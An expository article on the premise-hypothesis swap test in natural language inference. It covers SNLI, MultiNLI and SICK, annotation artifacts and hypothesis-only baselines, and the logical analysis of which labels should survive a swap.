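# Swapping premise and hypothesis: a symmetry test of whether a model infers relations between sentences

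## What is natural language inference, and why swap the two sentences?

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences in a fixed order and decides how the second, called the hypothesis, relates to the first, called the premise. The system takes the premise as given and answers *entailment* if the hypothesis must then be true, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. Older work calls this task recognising textual entailment.

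Researchers use NLI to measure language understanding because the right answer depends on what both sentences mean. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) pointed out in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that, to do well, a model has to handle quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity, among other things. Still, a high score may not show that the model has worked out the relation between the sentences. The swap test is one attempt to check this by running the model on the same pairs with premise and hypothesis exchanged, then comparing the results for each label.

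The premise *Two dogs are running through a field* can illustrate all three labels. The hypothesis *There are animals outdoors* follows from it, since dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so the pair is an entailment. *Some puppies are running to catch a stick* is neutral because the dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but neither follows from the premise. *The pets are sitting on a couch* is a contradiction if the pets are the same two dogs at the same moment, because a dog cannot run and sit at once.

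### Where the sentence pairs come from

These four sentences come from the instructions for writing the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The corpus has 570,152 sentence pairs. Nearly all its premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new ones: one that was "definitely a true description" of the photo, one that "might be a true description", and one that was "definitely a false description". Workers could use their knowledge of the world as well as the caption, so SNLI's entailments depend partly on common sense.

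Although workers never saw the photographs, Bowman and colleagues used them to control coreference, which is whether expressions in the two sentences refer to the same thing. In their example, one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if there were two boats. Asking for captions of one photo encourages workers to treat both sentences as descriptions of the same scene, which removes much, but not all, of this uncertainty.

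Four more workers labelled each pair in about a tenth of the corpus, giving each pair five labels including the original author's. At least three labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and that majority label became the official one. All five agreed for 58%. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when everyone agrees, was lowest for neutral pairs at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

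Photo captions cover a narrow range of English, so Williams and colleagues used much the same method to build a broader corpus, MultiNLI. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres of speech and writing, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents and fiction. Workers again wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one that was "definitely correct" about the situation or event, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect". The training data cover only five of the genres. The development and test data cover all ten and are split into a "matched" half, with the five genres used in training, and a "mismatched" half, with the other five.

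An earlier dataset, SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), was built from existing descriptions of pictures and videos. In *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) altered these sentences by rule, for instance by adding a negation, and combined the results into about 10,000 pairs. Crowd workers then labeled the pairs, so SICK's hypotheses were not written to fit a label, unlike all those in SNLI and MultiNLI.

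### How the wording gives the label away

People who write many captions fall into habits, which differ between true and false captions. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. An easy way to contradict a caption is to deny it, so words such as *nobody*, *no* and *never* point to contradiction. A safe way to write a true caption is to make it less specific than the original, so general words such as *animal*, *instrument* and *outdoors* point to entailment. Neutral hypotheses often add a detail that the premise does not settle, such as an adjective (*tall*, *sad*) or a purpose. The instructions probably encouraged some of this, since their example of a true caption contained both *animals* and *outdoors*, and their example of a neutral caption ended in a purpose, *to catch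 a stick*.

The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much a hypothesis's wording reveals about the label by training fastText, a simple classifier that looks at which words and word pairs a text contains, on the hypotheses alone. This model cannot infer how the two sentences relate, because it never sees the premise. It still chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, whereas always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

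They then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which fastText had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not, and ran three of the strongest NLI models of the time on each set. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap was wider on matched MultiNLI, at 87.6% against 64.1%. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is good evidence for that, but it does not show which pairs a model solved using cues and which it solved using meaning. For example, *animal* is a more general word than *dog*, so a model that answers "entailment" when *animal* appears may be using the relation between the two words or only the presence of *animal*.

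### What recent work finds

In the older datasets, the hypothesis alone still often gives away the label, and a neural classifier easily learns to exploit this. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, on SNLI twice. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. The words *nobody is* occur 1,784 times in the training data, always in examples labeled contradiction.

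Replacing crowd workers with language models makes the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B almost exactly the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers built on the language model BERT then scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting data, compared with 72% on SNLI. The models' text also had its own patterns. For example, GPT-4 wrote *swimming in a pool* more than 10,000 times in a training set of about 134,000 pairs.

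Some newer datasets seem to have fewer cues in their hypotheses. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, hid the premises from two large chat models. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell to between 21% and 29%, which the paper compares with the 33.3% that random guessing would give. This check is weaker than fastText's, however, because a classifier trained on the dataset's own hypotheses could have learned whatever cues they contain. For mathematical text, *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) likewise found current models less prone than the previous generation to answering from the hypothesis alone.

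*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on today's large language models. It tested eight models on new pairs built around Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, so none of the models could have seen the pairs before. The hypotheses imitated MultiNLI's style in 168 pairs and avoided its best-known cues in another 148. The experiment deleted words that a reader would need. With every noun removed, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the cue-free ones. With only nouns and verbs left, which removed *not*, *no* and *never*, all seven models tested this way kept more of it on the cue-free pairs (62–74%) than on the MultiNLI-style pairs (42–59%). So the models do use the cues, but they don't depend on them, because the same eight models were right 93–98% of the time on intact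 cue-free pairs. The exact figures deserve some caution, since most of the new pairs had only one human annotator and the cue-free hypotheses were also longer. But a model that can work with or without the cues may score well on MultiNLI either way, and the score won't show whether it relied on them.

### The proposal to swap

In September 2018, a few months after the work on artifacts, *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (Wang, Sun and Xing, 2018), presented at the AAAI conference the following year, suggested a check that needs no new sentences. Wang and colleagues argued that the label a worker had to produce influenced the worker's choice of words, which created a link between words and labels that a model can learn without attending to meaning. Swapping premise and hypothesis breaks this link. Each sentence keeps its meaning, but the hypothesis is now the original caption,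 whose author knew nothing of any label. If a model has learned to answer "contradiction" when *nobody* appears in the hypothesis, that rule no longer applies, because the word is now in the premise. Wang and colleagues gave a short logical argument that a model that judges meaning should keep roughly its old accuracy on contradiction and neutral pairs, but agree with the old label much less often on entailment pairs.

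The three dog pairs show what happens to the labels themselves:

| Premise after the swap | Hypothesis after the swap | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Two dogs are running through a field. | entailment | neutral |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Two dogs are running through a field. | neutral | neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Two dogs are running through a field. | contradiction | contradiction |

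After the swap, the entailment pair becomes neutral, because animals outdoors might be two dogs in a field or cows on a road. The neutral pair stays neutral, because there might be two or five puppies chasing a stick, and they might be on a beach. Other neutral pairs do change their label when swapped. The contradiction pair remains a contradiction on the same condition as before. If these pets are the two dogs and they are on a couch now, they are not running through a field.

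After the swap, all three pairs share one hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only model has to give them the same answer, whatever it has learned. Before the swap, it could use words in the hypotheses as clues. *Animals* and *outdoors* suggested entailment, while *couch* suggested contradiction, since 81% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions in the SNLI data that Proebsting and Poliak analysed. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) note in *Reverse-engineering NLI* that most SNLI captions serve as the premise of three pairs, one for each label, so the swap has the same effect across the corpus.

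However, the swap moves the tell-tale words without deleting them. A model that reacts to *nobody* in either sentence will still answer "contradiction", and will look consistent without having compared the sentences. The swap also introduces a length cue. SNLI's captions average 14.1 words and its hypotheses 8.3, so a swapped pair usually has an unusually long hypothesis, and long hypotheses in the training data tend to be neutral. A model that has learned this will answer "neutral" more often on swapped pairs, which is the right answer for most pairs that were entailments before the swap.

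## Which labels should survive a swap, and why?

Nobody can mark a model on a swapped pair without knowing the right answer for it. Wang and colleagues worked out the answers from propositional logic, the branch of logic that deals with whole statements and the words that join them, such as *and*, *not* and *if*. With P for the premise and H for the hypothesis, they wrote the three labels like this:

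- entailment: P → H (if P, then H)
- contradiction: P → ¬H (if P, then not H)
- neutral: P ⊥ H, where ⊥ stands for "no clear relation"

They then made three claims about any two statements A and B. A → ¬B is equivalent to B → ¬A, so a contradiction stays a contradiction after the swap. A ⊥ B is equivalent to B ⊥ A, so a neutral pair stays neutral. A → B and B → A have no clear relation, so an entailment in one order does not establish the label in the other.

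The claim about contradiction is correct for nearly all ordinary sentences, but the claim about neutral pairs is correct for only some pairs. The argument needs to be reworked even where its conclusion is right, because under the arrow's usual meaning no pair of sentences could be neutral.

### Why contradiction works in both directions

The claim about contradiction rests on contraposition, the principle that "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A". For example, *if it is a dog, it is an animal* and *if it is not an animal, it is not a dog* both rule out a dog that is not an animal, and nothing else.

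The contradiction label should survive a swap. One of the sample pairs that Blanck and colleagues gave language models to imitate has the premise *A brown dog is running across the snowy ground* and the hypothesis *A dog is asleep*. If both sentences are about one dog at one moment, the premise implies that the dog is not asleep. By contraposition, the hypothesis implies that the dog is not running, so the sentences still contradict each other when they are exchanged.

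Entailment, by contrast, may not survive a swap. The same premise entails *A dog is outside*. Swapping the two sentences gives "if a dog is outside, a brown dog is running across the snowy ground". This is the converse of the original conditional, and the converse of a true conditional can be false. The contrapositive, "if no dog is outside, no brown dog is running across the snowy ground", is true, but it is not the swapped pair. Entailment holds in both directions only when the two sentences entail each other, as paraphrases do.

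### Why the original formulas leave no room for neutral pairs

In propositional logic, A → B normally stands for the material conditional, which is false if A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, Philo of Megara proposed this definition in antiquity, and Gottlob Frege's logic of 1879 has it at its core. Every logic textbook now includes it, although students don't usually find it obviously correct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* notes. One reason is that any conditional with a false first part is true under this definition, including *if Paris is in Spain, dogs can fly*.

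In January 2026, Blanck and colleagues pointed out that this arrow cannot express the three NLI labels. From here on, a is the premise of the original pair and b its hypothesis, and the letters stay with their sentences after a swap. A neutral pair is one that is neither an entailment nor a contradiction, so its formula should be ¬(a → b) ∧ ¬(a → ¬b), where ∧ means "and". A truth table covers every case:

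| a | b | a → b (entailment) | a → ¬b (contradiction) | Neither (neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | true | false |

The last column is false in every row. A neutral pair would need both a → b and a → ¬b to fail. The first fails only when a is true and b is false, and the second only when both are true, so b would have to be true and false at once.

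The lower half of the table is just as awkward, because a false premise both entails and contradicts every hypothesis. If no dogs were running through any field, *Two dogs are running through a field* would entail *There are animals outdoors* and also contradict it.

The claim about entailment also fails on this reading. A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, and then B → A is true. At least one of the two therefore always holds, so one of any two captions would have to entail the other, even if they were unrelated. These problems are not visible in Wang and colleagues' paper because they gave neutral its own symbol and never wrote it in terms of the other two labels.

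In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning (2009) had already used a definition that avoids the problem. They call neutral pairs "compatible", meaning that the premise entails neither the hypothesis nor its negation. Denying an entailment is a much weaker claim than denying a material conditional. *A dog is running* does not entail *A puppy is running* if a dog could run while no puppy did, but the material conditional is false only if a dog is actually running and no puppy is.

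### Bringing in possible situations

Blanck and colleagues fix the formulas by applying them to every possible situation, not only the actual one. They write □ for "in every possible situation" and ◇ for "in at least one possible situation". On their strict-conditional reading, a premise a entails a hypothesis b if b is true in every possible situation in which a is true, written □(a → b). The premise contradicts the hypothesis if b is false in all those situations, written □(a → ¬b).

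A pair is neutral if a and b are both true in one possible situation, and a is true and b is false in another. For example, the premise about two dogs running through a field and the hypothesis about puppies running to catch a stick are a neutral pair. The dogs could be puppies chasing a stick, or they could be old dogs chasing a rabbit. The truth table could not represent neutral pairs because it allowed only one situation at a time.

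The idea is about a century old. Gherardi and Orlandelli (2022) recount in *Non-Normal Super-Strict Implications* that the logician C. I. Lewis accepted material implication for some purposes, but not for expressing logical entailment. For that he proposed strict implication, which holds when the first statement cannot be true while the second is false.

Contradiction remains symmetric on this reading, because contraposition works inside each situation separately. This holds however broadly we define "possible". For SNLI's labels, a situation is possible if everyday knowledge allows it, which rules out a dog that runs while sitting. But the same situations must count as possible after the sentences are swapped. If a reader uses each premise to decide which unlikely situations to ignore, the proof no longer applies to that reader's labels.

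A premise that cannot be true causes a different difficulty. It is never true when the hypothesis is false, so it entails every hypothesis. It also contradicts every hypothesis, because the two are never true together. Lewis argued that an impossible statement implies everything. Suppose it is raining and also not raining. Then it is raining, so it is also true that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. But it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese. Some logicians reject the conclusion because they think one statement entails another only if the two are connected.

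A labelling task that allows one answer per pair cannot use a pair with two, whoever is right about logic in general. *Identification of Entailment and Contradiction Relations for Natural Language Argumentation* (2024) describes a system that represents sentences as logical formulas and uses automated reasoning to check for entailment and contradiction separately. When both checks succeeded, the pair fitted none of the three labels, and the experiments excluded it. An inconsistent premise would produce this result, but every premise was consistent in a random sample of 1,000 items from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations.

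Blanck and colleagues' existential-import reading removes the double labels by adding a condition: the premise must be possible. The name comes from traditional logic, in which *All crows are black* is true only if there are some crows. The two readings compare as follows, with ∨ for "or":

| Label of (a, b) | Strict-conditional reading | Existential-import reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | □(a → b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → b) |
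| Contradiction | □(a → ¬b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → ¬b) |
| Neutral | ◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b) | ¬◇a ∨ (◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b)) |

Neutral still means "neither entailment nor contradiction". An impossible premise can no longer entail or contradict anything, so every pair with such a premise is neutral.

The existential-import formula for entailment is identical to what Gherardi and Orlandelli call super-strict implication, so their results apply here. If one statement implies another in this sense, it does not also imply the other's negation, so no pair can be both an entailment and a contradiction. However, contraposition no longer holds in general. Suppose a implies b, and b is true in every possible situation. The contrapositive starts from "not b", which is impossible, so it fails the added condition. This loss is small, but the argument that contradiction is symmetric depended entirely on contraposition.

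The added condition suits SNLI's premises because they are captions of real photographs, and anything photographed must be possible. The hypotheses might not describe something possible, since workers wrote a third of them to be false, and a swap makes the hypothesis the premise.

### What each reading implies for a swapped pair

Write E(a,b), C(a,b) and N(a,b) for the three labels of a pair with premise a and hypothesis b. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, proposed three rules that connect a pair with its swapped version:

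- C(a,b) → C(b,a): if a contradicts b, then b contradicts a.
- E(a,b) → ¬C(b,a): if a entails b, then b does not contradict a.
- N(a,b) → ¬C(b,a): if a is neutral towards b, then b does not contradict a.

They regarded such constraints as intrinsic to human reasoning and looked for sentences that made models break them. Whether the rules are valid depends on the reading, however, and none of the three readings makes all of them hold without exception:

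| Rule | Material conditional | Strict-conditional reading | Existential-import reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(a,b) → C(b,a) | holds | holds | fails if a is possible and b impossible |
| E(a,b) → ¬C(b,a) | fails if a is false | fails if a is impossible | holds |
| N(a,b) → ¬C(b,a) | holds, but only because no pair is neutral | holds | fails if a is impossible and b possible |

Contradiction is symmetric on the strict-conditional reading, because contraposition turns "a is never true together with b" into "b is never true together with a". On the existential-import reading, C(b,a) also requires b to be possible, which C(a,b) does not guarantee. Symmetry therefore fails exactly when the premise is possible and the hypothesis is not.

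For the rule about entailment, suppose that a entails b and b contradicts a. In any situation where a was true, b would also be true, which would make a false, so a must be impossible. On the strict-conditional reading, an impossible sentence entails everything and everything contradicts it, so the rule fails when a is impossible. The existential-import reading doesn't count such pairs as entailments, so the rule holds.

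The rule about neutral pairs, by contrast, holds on the strict-conditional reading, where a pair is neutral only if both sentences can be true together, so b cannot contradict a. It fails on the existential-import reading, where a pair can be neutral merely because a is impossible. Any possible sentence contradicts an impossible one, so when b is possible, swapping such a pair turns it into a contradiction.

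Here is a contradiction that does not survive the swap under existential import:

- Premise: *A man is standing next to a ladder.*
- Hypothesis: *The man is taller than himself.*

The premise is possible, and the hypothesis is false in every situation where the premise is true, so the pair is a contradiction. After the swap, the premise is that a man is taller than himself. This is impossible, so it neither entails nor contradicts anything, and the pair is neutral. On the strict-conditional reading, the swapped pair is still a contradiction, but also an entailment.

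Only a rather strange caption would produce this case, because a caption can be false of one photo and still describe an ordinary scene. In another of Blanck and colleagues' sample pairs, the premise describes a girl in a blue costume who holds a hula hoop and gazes into the camera, and the contradictory hypothesis is *a girl is dead*. That hypothesis cannot be true of the girl in the photo, but it describes a possible situation, so the contradiction holds in both orders.

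When both sentences are possible, the added condition makes no difference in either order, so the two modal readings give the same labels and all three rules hold. For ordinary captions, Wang and colleagues' conclusion about contradiction therefore holds under either reading, though their formulas did not establish it. Where the readings give different labels, Blanck and colleagues could also use a trained model's answers to see which reading fits better ("Do later models respect the symmetry?").

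### From three labels to seven relations

Under the three rules, an entailed or neutral pair cannot become a contradiction when swapped, but its new label could be either entailment or neutral. The new label depends on whether the hypothesis entails the premise, which cannot be determined from the original label. MacCartney and Manning's model of inference has a finer set of relations that distinguishes these two cases.

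MacCartney and Manning treat a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two sentences, a and b, divide all possible situations into four groups, in which both are true, only a is true, only b is true, or neither is true. Each group may or may not be empty, which gives sixteen patterns. In nine of these, at least one sentence is true in every possible situation or in none. They leave those nine aside because tautologies and contradictions are rare in everyday speech, and keep the other seven.

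The table shows which groups contain at least one situation. The examples are theirs. Each word or phrase completes a sentence about the same thing, so *crow* and *bird* stand for *X is a crow* and *X is a bird*.

| Relation of a to b | Example | Both true | Only a true | Only b true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | yes | no | no | yes |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | yes | no | yes | yes |
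| Reverse entailment | European, French | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | no | yes | yes | no |
| Alternation | cat, dog | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Equivalence is mutual entailment, and forward entailment is one-way entailment. Under negation and alternation, two terms can't both apply to the same thing. Negation also requires that one of them apply, as with "human" and "nonhuman", while alternation allows neither, as with "cat" and "dog". Cover requires at least one term to apply but allows both. For example, everything is an animal or nonhuman, and a horse is both.

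Two of the four groups determine the NLI label. If no situation makes only a true, the pair is an entailment. If no situation makes both true, it is a contradiction. If both kinds of situation exist, it is neutral. MacCartney and Manning group the relations in the same way, and *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses this assignment to turn the seven relations into the three labels.

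A swap exchanges the "only a" and "only b" groups and leaves the other two alone. Everything else follows from that:

| Relation before the swap | Label before | Relation after the swap | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | entailment | equivalence | entailment |
| Forward entailment | entailment | reverse entailment | **neutral** |
| Reverse entailment | neutral | forward entailment | **entailment** |
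| Negation | contradiction | negation | contradiction |
| Alternation | contradiction | alternation | contradiction |
| Cover | neutral | cover | neutral |
| Independence | neutral | independence | neutral |

A contradiction stays a contradiction because two sentences that can't both be true still can't be after a swap. An entailed pair keeps its label if each sentence entails the other, and otherwise becomes neutral. A neutral pair stays neutral unless its hypothesis entails its premise, in which case it becomes an entailment. No entailed or neutral pair can become a contradiction, because its sentences are both true in some situation, in either order.

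Some neutral pairs are cases of reverse entailment, which the phrase "no clear relation" does not describe well. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the premise is *I bought books* and the hypothesis is *I bought 5 books*. The hypothesis entails the premise, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis, so the pair is neutral. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that such pairs may change their label when swapped, but assumed that most neutral pairs do not. How far that is true depends on what the workers wrote ("When does a neutral pair stop being neutral?").

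Feng and colleagues left out two of the seven relations when their network compares words. They omitted cover because it is extremely rare in current NLI datasets, and negation because it behaves almost exactly like alternation. Neither omission affects the swap, since cover, negation and alternation are all symmetric. To score a pair of words for reverse entailment, the network swaps the words and applies the weights it uses for forward entailment, so the two relations mirror each other by design.

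### What the table takes for granted

The seven relations assume that neither sentence is impossible and neither is necessarily true. Only the first assumption matters for the labels. Any caption entails a necessarily true hypothesis such as *Every dog is a dog*, but that hypothesis does not entail the caption, so the swap changes the label from entailment to neutral, as it does for any other one-way entailment. If the premise is impossible, the strict-conditional reading labels the pair both entailment and contradiction. The existential-import reading labels it neutral, but if the other sentence is possible, the label becomes contradiction after the swap, a change the table excludes.

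The test also assumes that a sentence means the same in either position. Blanck and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, but it is doubtful for some sentences in SNLI. *The man is asleep* naturally refers to a man mentioned in the previous sentence. If it comes first, no man has been mentioned yet, and a reader may be less sure that the next sentence is about the same man. The logic still holds for any two fixed meanings, but here the swap has changed one of them.

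### General words and general sentences

*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) describes entailment as the case where, ideally, every item in the hypothesis is equivalent to something in the premise or more general than it. One item that is more specific, or new and unrelated, is enough to make the pair neutral. A single opposition can make the pair a contradiction, even if the other items match or are more general.

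This explains the swap quite well for simple affirmative sentences. If the premise is *A brown dog is running across the snowy ground* and the hypothesis is *A dog is outside*, the hypothesis is more general at every point. After the swap, it is more specific at every point, so the entailment becomes neutral. If the original hypothesis is *A dog is asleep*, *dog* is again more general than *brown dog*, but *asleep* is opposed to *running*. The swap reverses the relation between *dog* and *brown dog* but leaves the opposition unchanged, so the contradiction remains.

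Other words can reverse the direction of entailment. *Some cats are playing* entails *Some animals are playing*, but *All animals are playing* entails *All cats are playing*. *No* also makes the entailment run from the more general noun to the more specific one, so *No fish talk* entails *No carp talk*. A model that has learned to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more general noun, and "neutral" whenever it has the more specific one, gets this last pair wrong in both orders. It labels the entailment neutral and, after the swap, labels the neutral pair an entailment.

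The label for a pair containing words like *all* and *no* can depend on whether the things they describe are assumed to exist, which is a separate question from whether the premise is possible. *All the cats outside are asleep* and *No cats outside are asleep* look like a contradiction, but if there are no cats outside, a logician who doesn't require *all* to have existential import counts both as true. On that reading the pair is independent, and so neutral. MacCartney and Manning treat *no* and *every* as mutually exclusive only on the assumption that there is something for them to apply to. People may disagree about the label, but alternation (mutual exclusion) and independence are both symmetric, so either label should survive the swap.

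## When does a neutral pair stop being neutral?

The pair *I bought books* and *I bought 5 books* is one of three exceptions that Wang and colleagues gave to their claim about neutral pairs. In the other two, the hypothesis adds what the books were about (history) or where the speaker bought them (a shop near campus). All three are cases of reverse entailment. They are neutral in the original order, because the speaker may have bought two novels online, but become entailments after the swap, because buying any of these more specific sets of books entails buying books.

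The exceptions matter because the swap test scores a model against the original label. When *I bought 5 books* becomes the premise and *I bought books* the hypothesis, the correct answer is "entailment", but the test still counts only "neutral" as correct. A few such pairs would have little effect on the scores. If there are many, a model that reasons well will score clearly worse on neutral pairs after the swap, which Wang and colleagues would count against it.

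### Adding detail and leaving it out

Each of the three hypotheses repeats the premise and adds a detail. The longer sentence is true only when the shorter one is, so the longer entails the shorter. The shorter does not entail the longer unless it already guarantees the added detail.

*NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) turned this into rules for a program that rewrites hypotheses to find pairs that NLI models misclassify. Adding an adjective to a noun, an adverb to a verb or a prepositional phrase to a sentence usually makes the sentence more specific.

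An added adjective has the opposite effect after the word *all*. In an example from *MonaLog* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), *All schoolgirls are on the train* entails *All happy schoolgirls are on the train*, so the pair changes from entailment to neutral when swapped. With some other adjectives, the noun no longer literally applies. *A cartoon airplane is landing* has one more word than *An airplane is landing*, but a cartoon airplane is not an airplane, so neither sentence entails the other.

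Many neutral hypotheses add one thing and leave out another, and those pairs stay neutral. Suppose the premise is *A brown dog is running across the snowy ground*:

| Hypothesis | Adds | Leaves out | Label after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brown dog is running across the snowy ground after a rabbit. | the rabbit | nothing | entailment |
| A dog is running across the snowy ground after a rabbit. | the rabbit | the colour | neutral |
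| A dog is hungry. | the hunger | the colour, the running and the snow | neutral |

All three pairs are neutral before the swap. The hypothesis entails the premise only if it contains all the premise's information, and one missing adjective is enough to prevent that. So a neutral label covers quite different relations. Zheng and Zhu therefore did not let their program turn neutral pairs into new entailments or contradictions, because it could not determine the resulting label with certainty.

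### Why crowd workers add detail

For neutral pairs, SNLI's instructions asked workers for a caption that "might be a true description" of the photo. Workers saw only the first caption, so they had to write about something it left open. An easy way to do this is to keep the scene and add a fact, such as someone's age, mood or reason for being there. This fits the extra adjectives and purposes that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI's neutral hypotheses.

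Kalouli, Crouch and colleagues (2018) observed in *Graph Knowledge Representations for SICK* that people who have to write a sentence that follows from another one, or contradicts it, tend to change as little as possible, often a single word. The observation does not cover neutral sentences, but if workers save effort on those too, the smallest change is often to copy the premise and add a word or phrase, which usually produces a reverse entailment.

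The instruction also gave workers no reason to think about the opposite direction, and explanations of the labels reflect this. *e-SNLI* (2018) lists common patterns in these explanations, including "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs. This pattern rules out entailment from premise to hypothesis but not from hypothesis to premise. The patterns for contradiction include "either … or", with the two sentences in either order.

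### The argument from falling accuracy

Wang and colleagues took their results as evidence that neutral pairs usually stay neutral after the swap. They reported that, for most of the models they tested, swapping reduced accuracy by very similar amounts on contradiction and neutral pairs. Since contradictions keep their label, they conjectured that neutral pairs keep theirs about as often.

These are the drops on the test set, in percentage points, for the six neural networks in their experiment ("How did the neural models of 2018 do?"):

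| Model | Drop on contradiction pairs | Drop on neutral pairs | Larger drop divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 16.0 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| InferSent | 17.7 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| DGA | 6.1 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| ESIM | 16.0 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| KIM | 4.9 | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| ADV | 10.5 | 19.8 | 1.9 |

Only DGA has similar drops for contradiction and neutral pairs. For the other five models, one drop is about twice the other, but which one is larger varies by model. The averages over all six models are similar (11.9 points for contradiction and 10.3 for neutral) only because these differences cancel out. On the test set, CBOW lost more on contradiction pairs, but on the development set it lost 12.3 points on contradiction pairs and 26.1 on neutral ones.

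Even equal drops would not have supported the conclusion, because a model's accuracy can fall for two reasons. The model may have relied on cues that the swap removed, or the old label may now be wrong. Let r be the share of neutral pairs that become entailments. Let p be the rate at which the model answers "neutral" on the pairs that are still neutral, and q the rate at which it gives that answer on the pairs that are not. Its score on swapped neutral pairs, marked by the old label, is then

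(1 − r)p + rq

InferSent scored 79.5% on neutral pairs before the swap and 71.2% after it. If no labels changed, r is 0 and p is 71.2%, so the model got worse by 8.3 points. If instead one neutral pair in eight became an entailment, and InferSent still labeled a fifth of those pairs neutral, then p is 78.5% and the model got worse by only one point. Both cases fit the published scores, so we can't tell from the scores how many labels changed.

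Comparing neutral pairs with contradictions would help only if losing the cues lowered a model's score equally on both, and there is no reason to expect that. The unusual length of swapped hypotheses, for example, may make a model more likely to answer "neutral", which would protect its score on neutral pairs and lower its score on contradictions. That may be why the scores of CBOW, InferSent and ESIM fell about twice as much on contradictions as on neutral pairs.

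Scores for KIM and ADV fell more on neutral pairs than on contradictions. Wang and colleagues suggested one possible explanation: these models ignore misleading cues better than the others, so their neutral scores fell because the correct labels for some pairs had changed. This may be right, but only if enough labels changed to cause a visible drop, which conflicts with the defence of the test that too few change to matter.

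The paper's error analysis has a similar problem. It lists the 400 pairs that each of five models most often got wrong after the swap. Between 20% and 23% of each list were neutral pairs that the model had called entailments. If a pair is like the ones about books, the model's answer was correct but is listed as a mistake. Counting such pairs would require reading them.

### Counting the changed labels in SICK

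SICK allows a better estimate, because people judged its pairs in both orders. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, explain that ten people judged each pair, five in each order, and that the majority decided the label. Kalouli, Crouch and colleagues counted the resulting combinations. Each pair has two judgements, one per order, so a pair can contribute two neutral judgements, one or none:

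| Labels in the two orders | Pairs | Neutral judgements | Of these, entailments in the other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral and neutral | 4,992 | 9,984 | 0 |
| entailment and neutral | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| entailment and entailment | 1,300 | 0 | 0 |
| contradiction and contradiction | 1,424 | 0 | 0 |
| contradiction and neutral | 603 | 603 | 0 |
| entailment and contradiction | 8 | 0 | 0 |
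| **Total** | **9,840** | **12,100** | **1,513** |

Of 12,100 neutral judgements, 1,513 (12.5%) become entailments when the premise and hypothesis swap places. A model in Blanck and colleagues' study labelled a similar share of swapped neutral pairs, 12.8%, as entailments ("Do later models respect the symmetry?"), but a model's answers are not evidence of the right label.

The calculation has to include both orders because SICK puts the entailing sentence first in all 1,513 of its one-way entailments. Anyone who swapped only the pairs labelled neutral in the published order would therefore find no new entailments, and might wrongly conclude that the problem does not exist.

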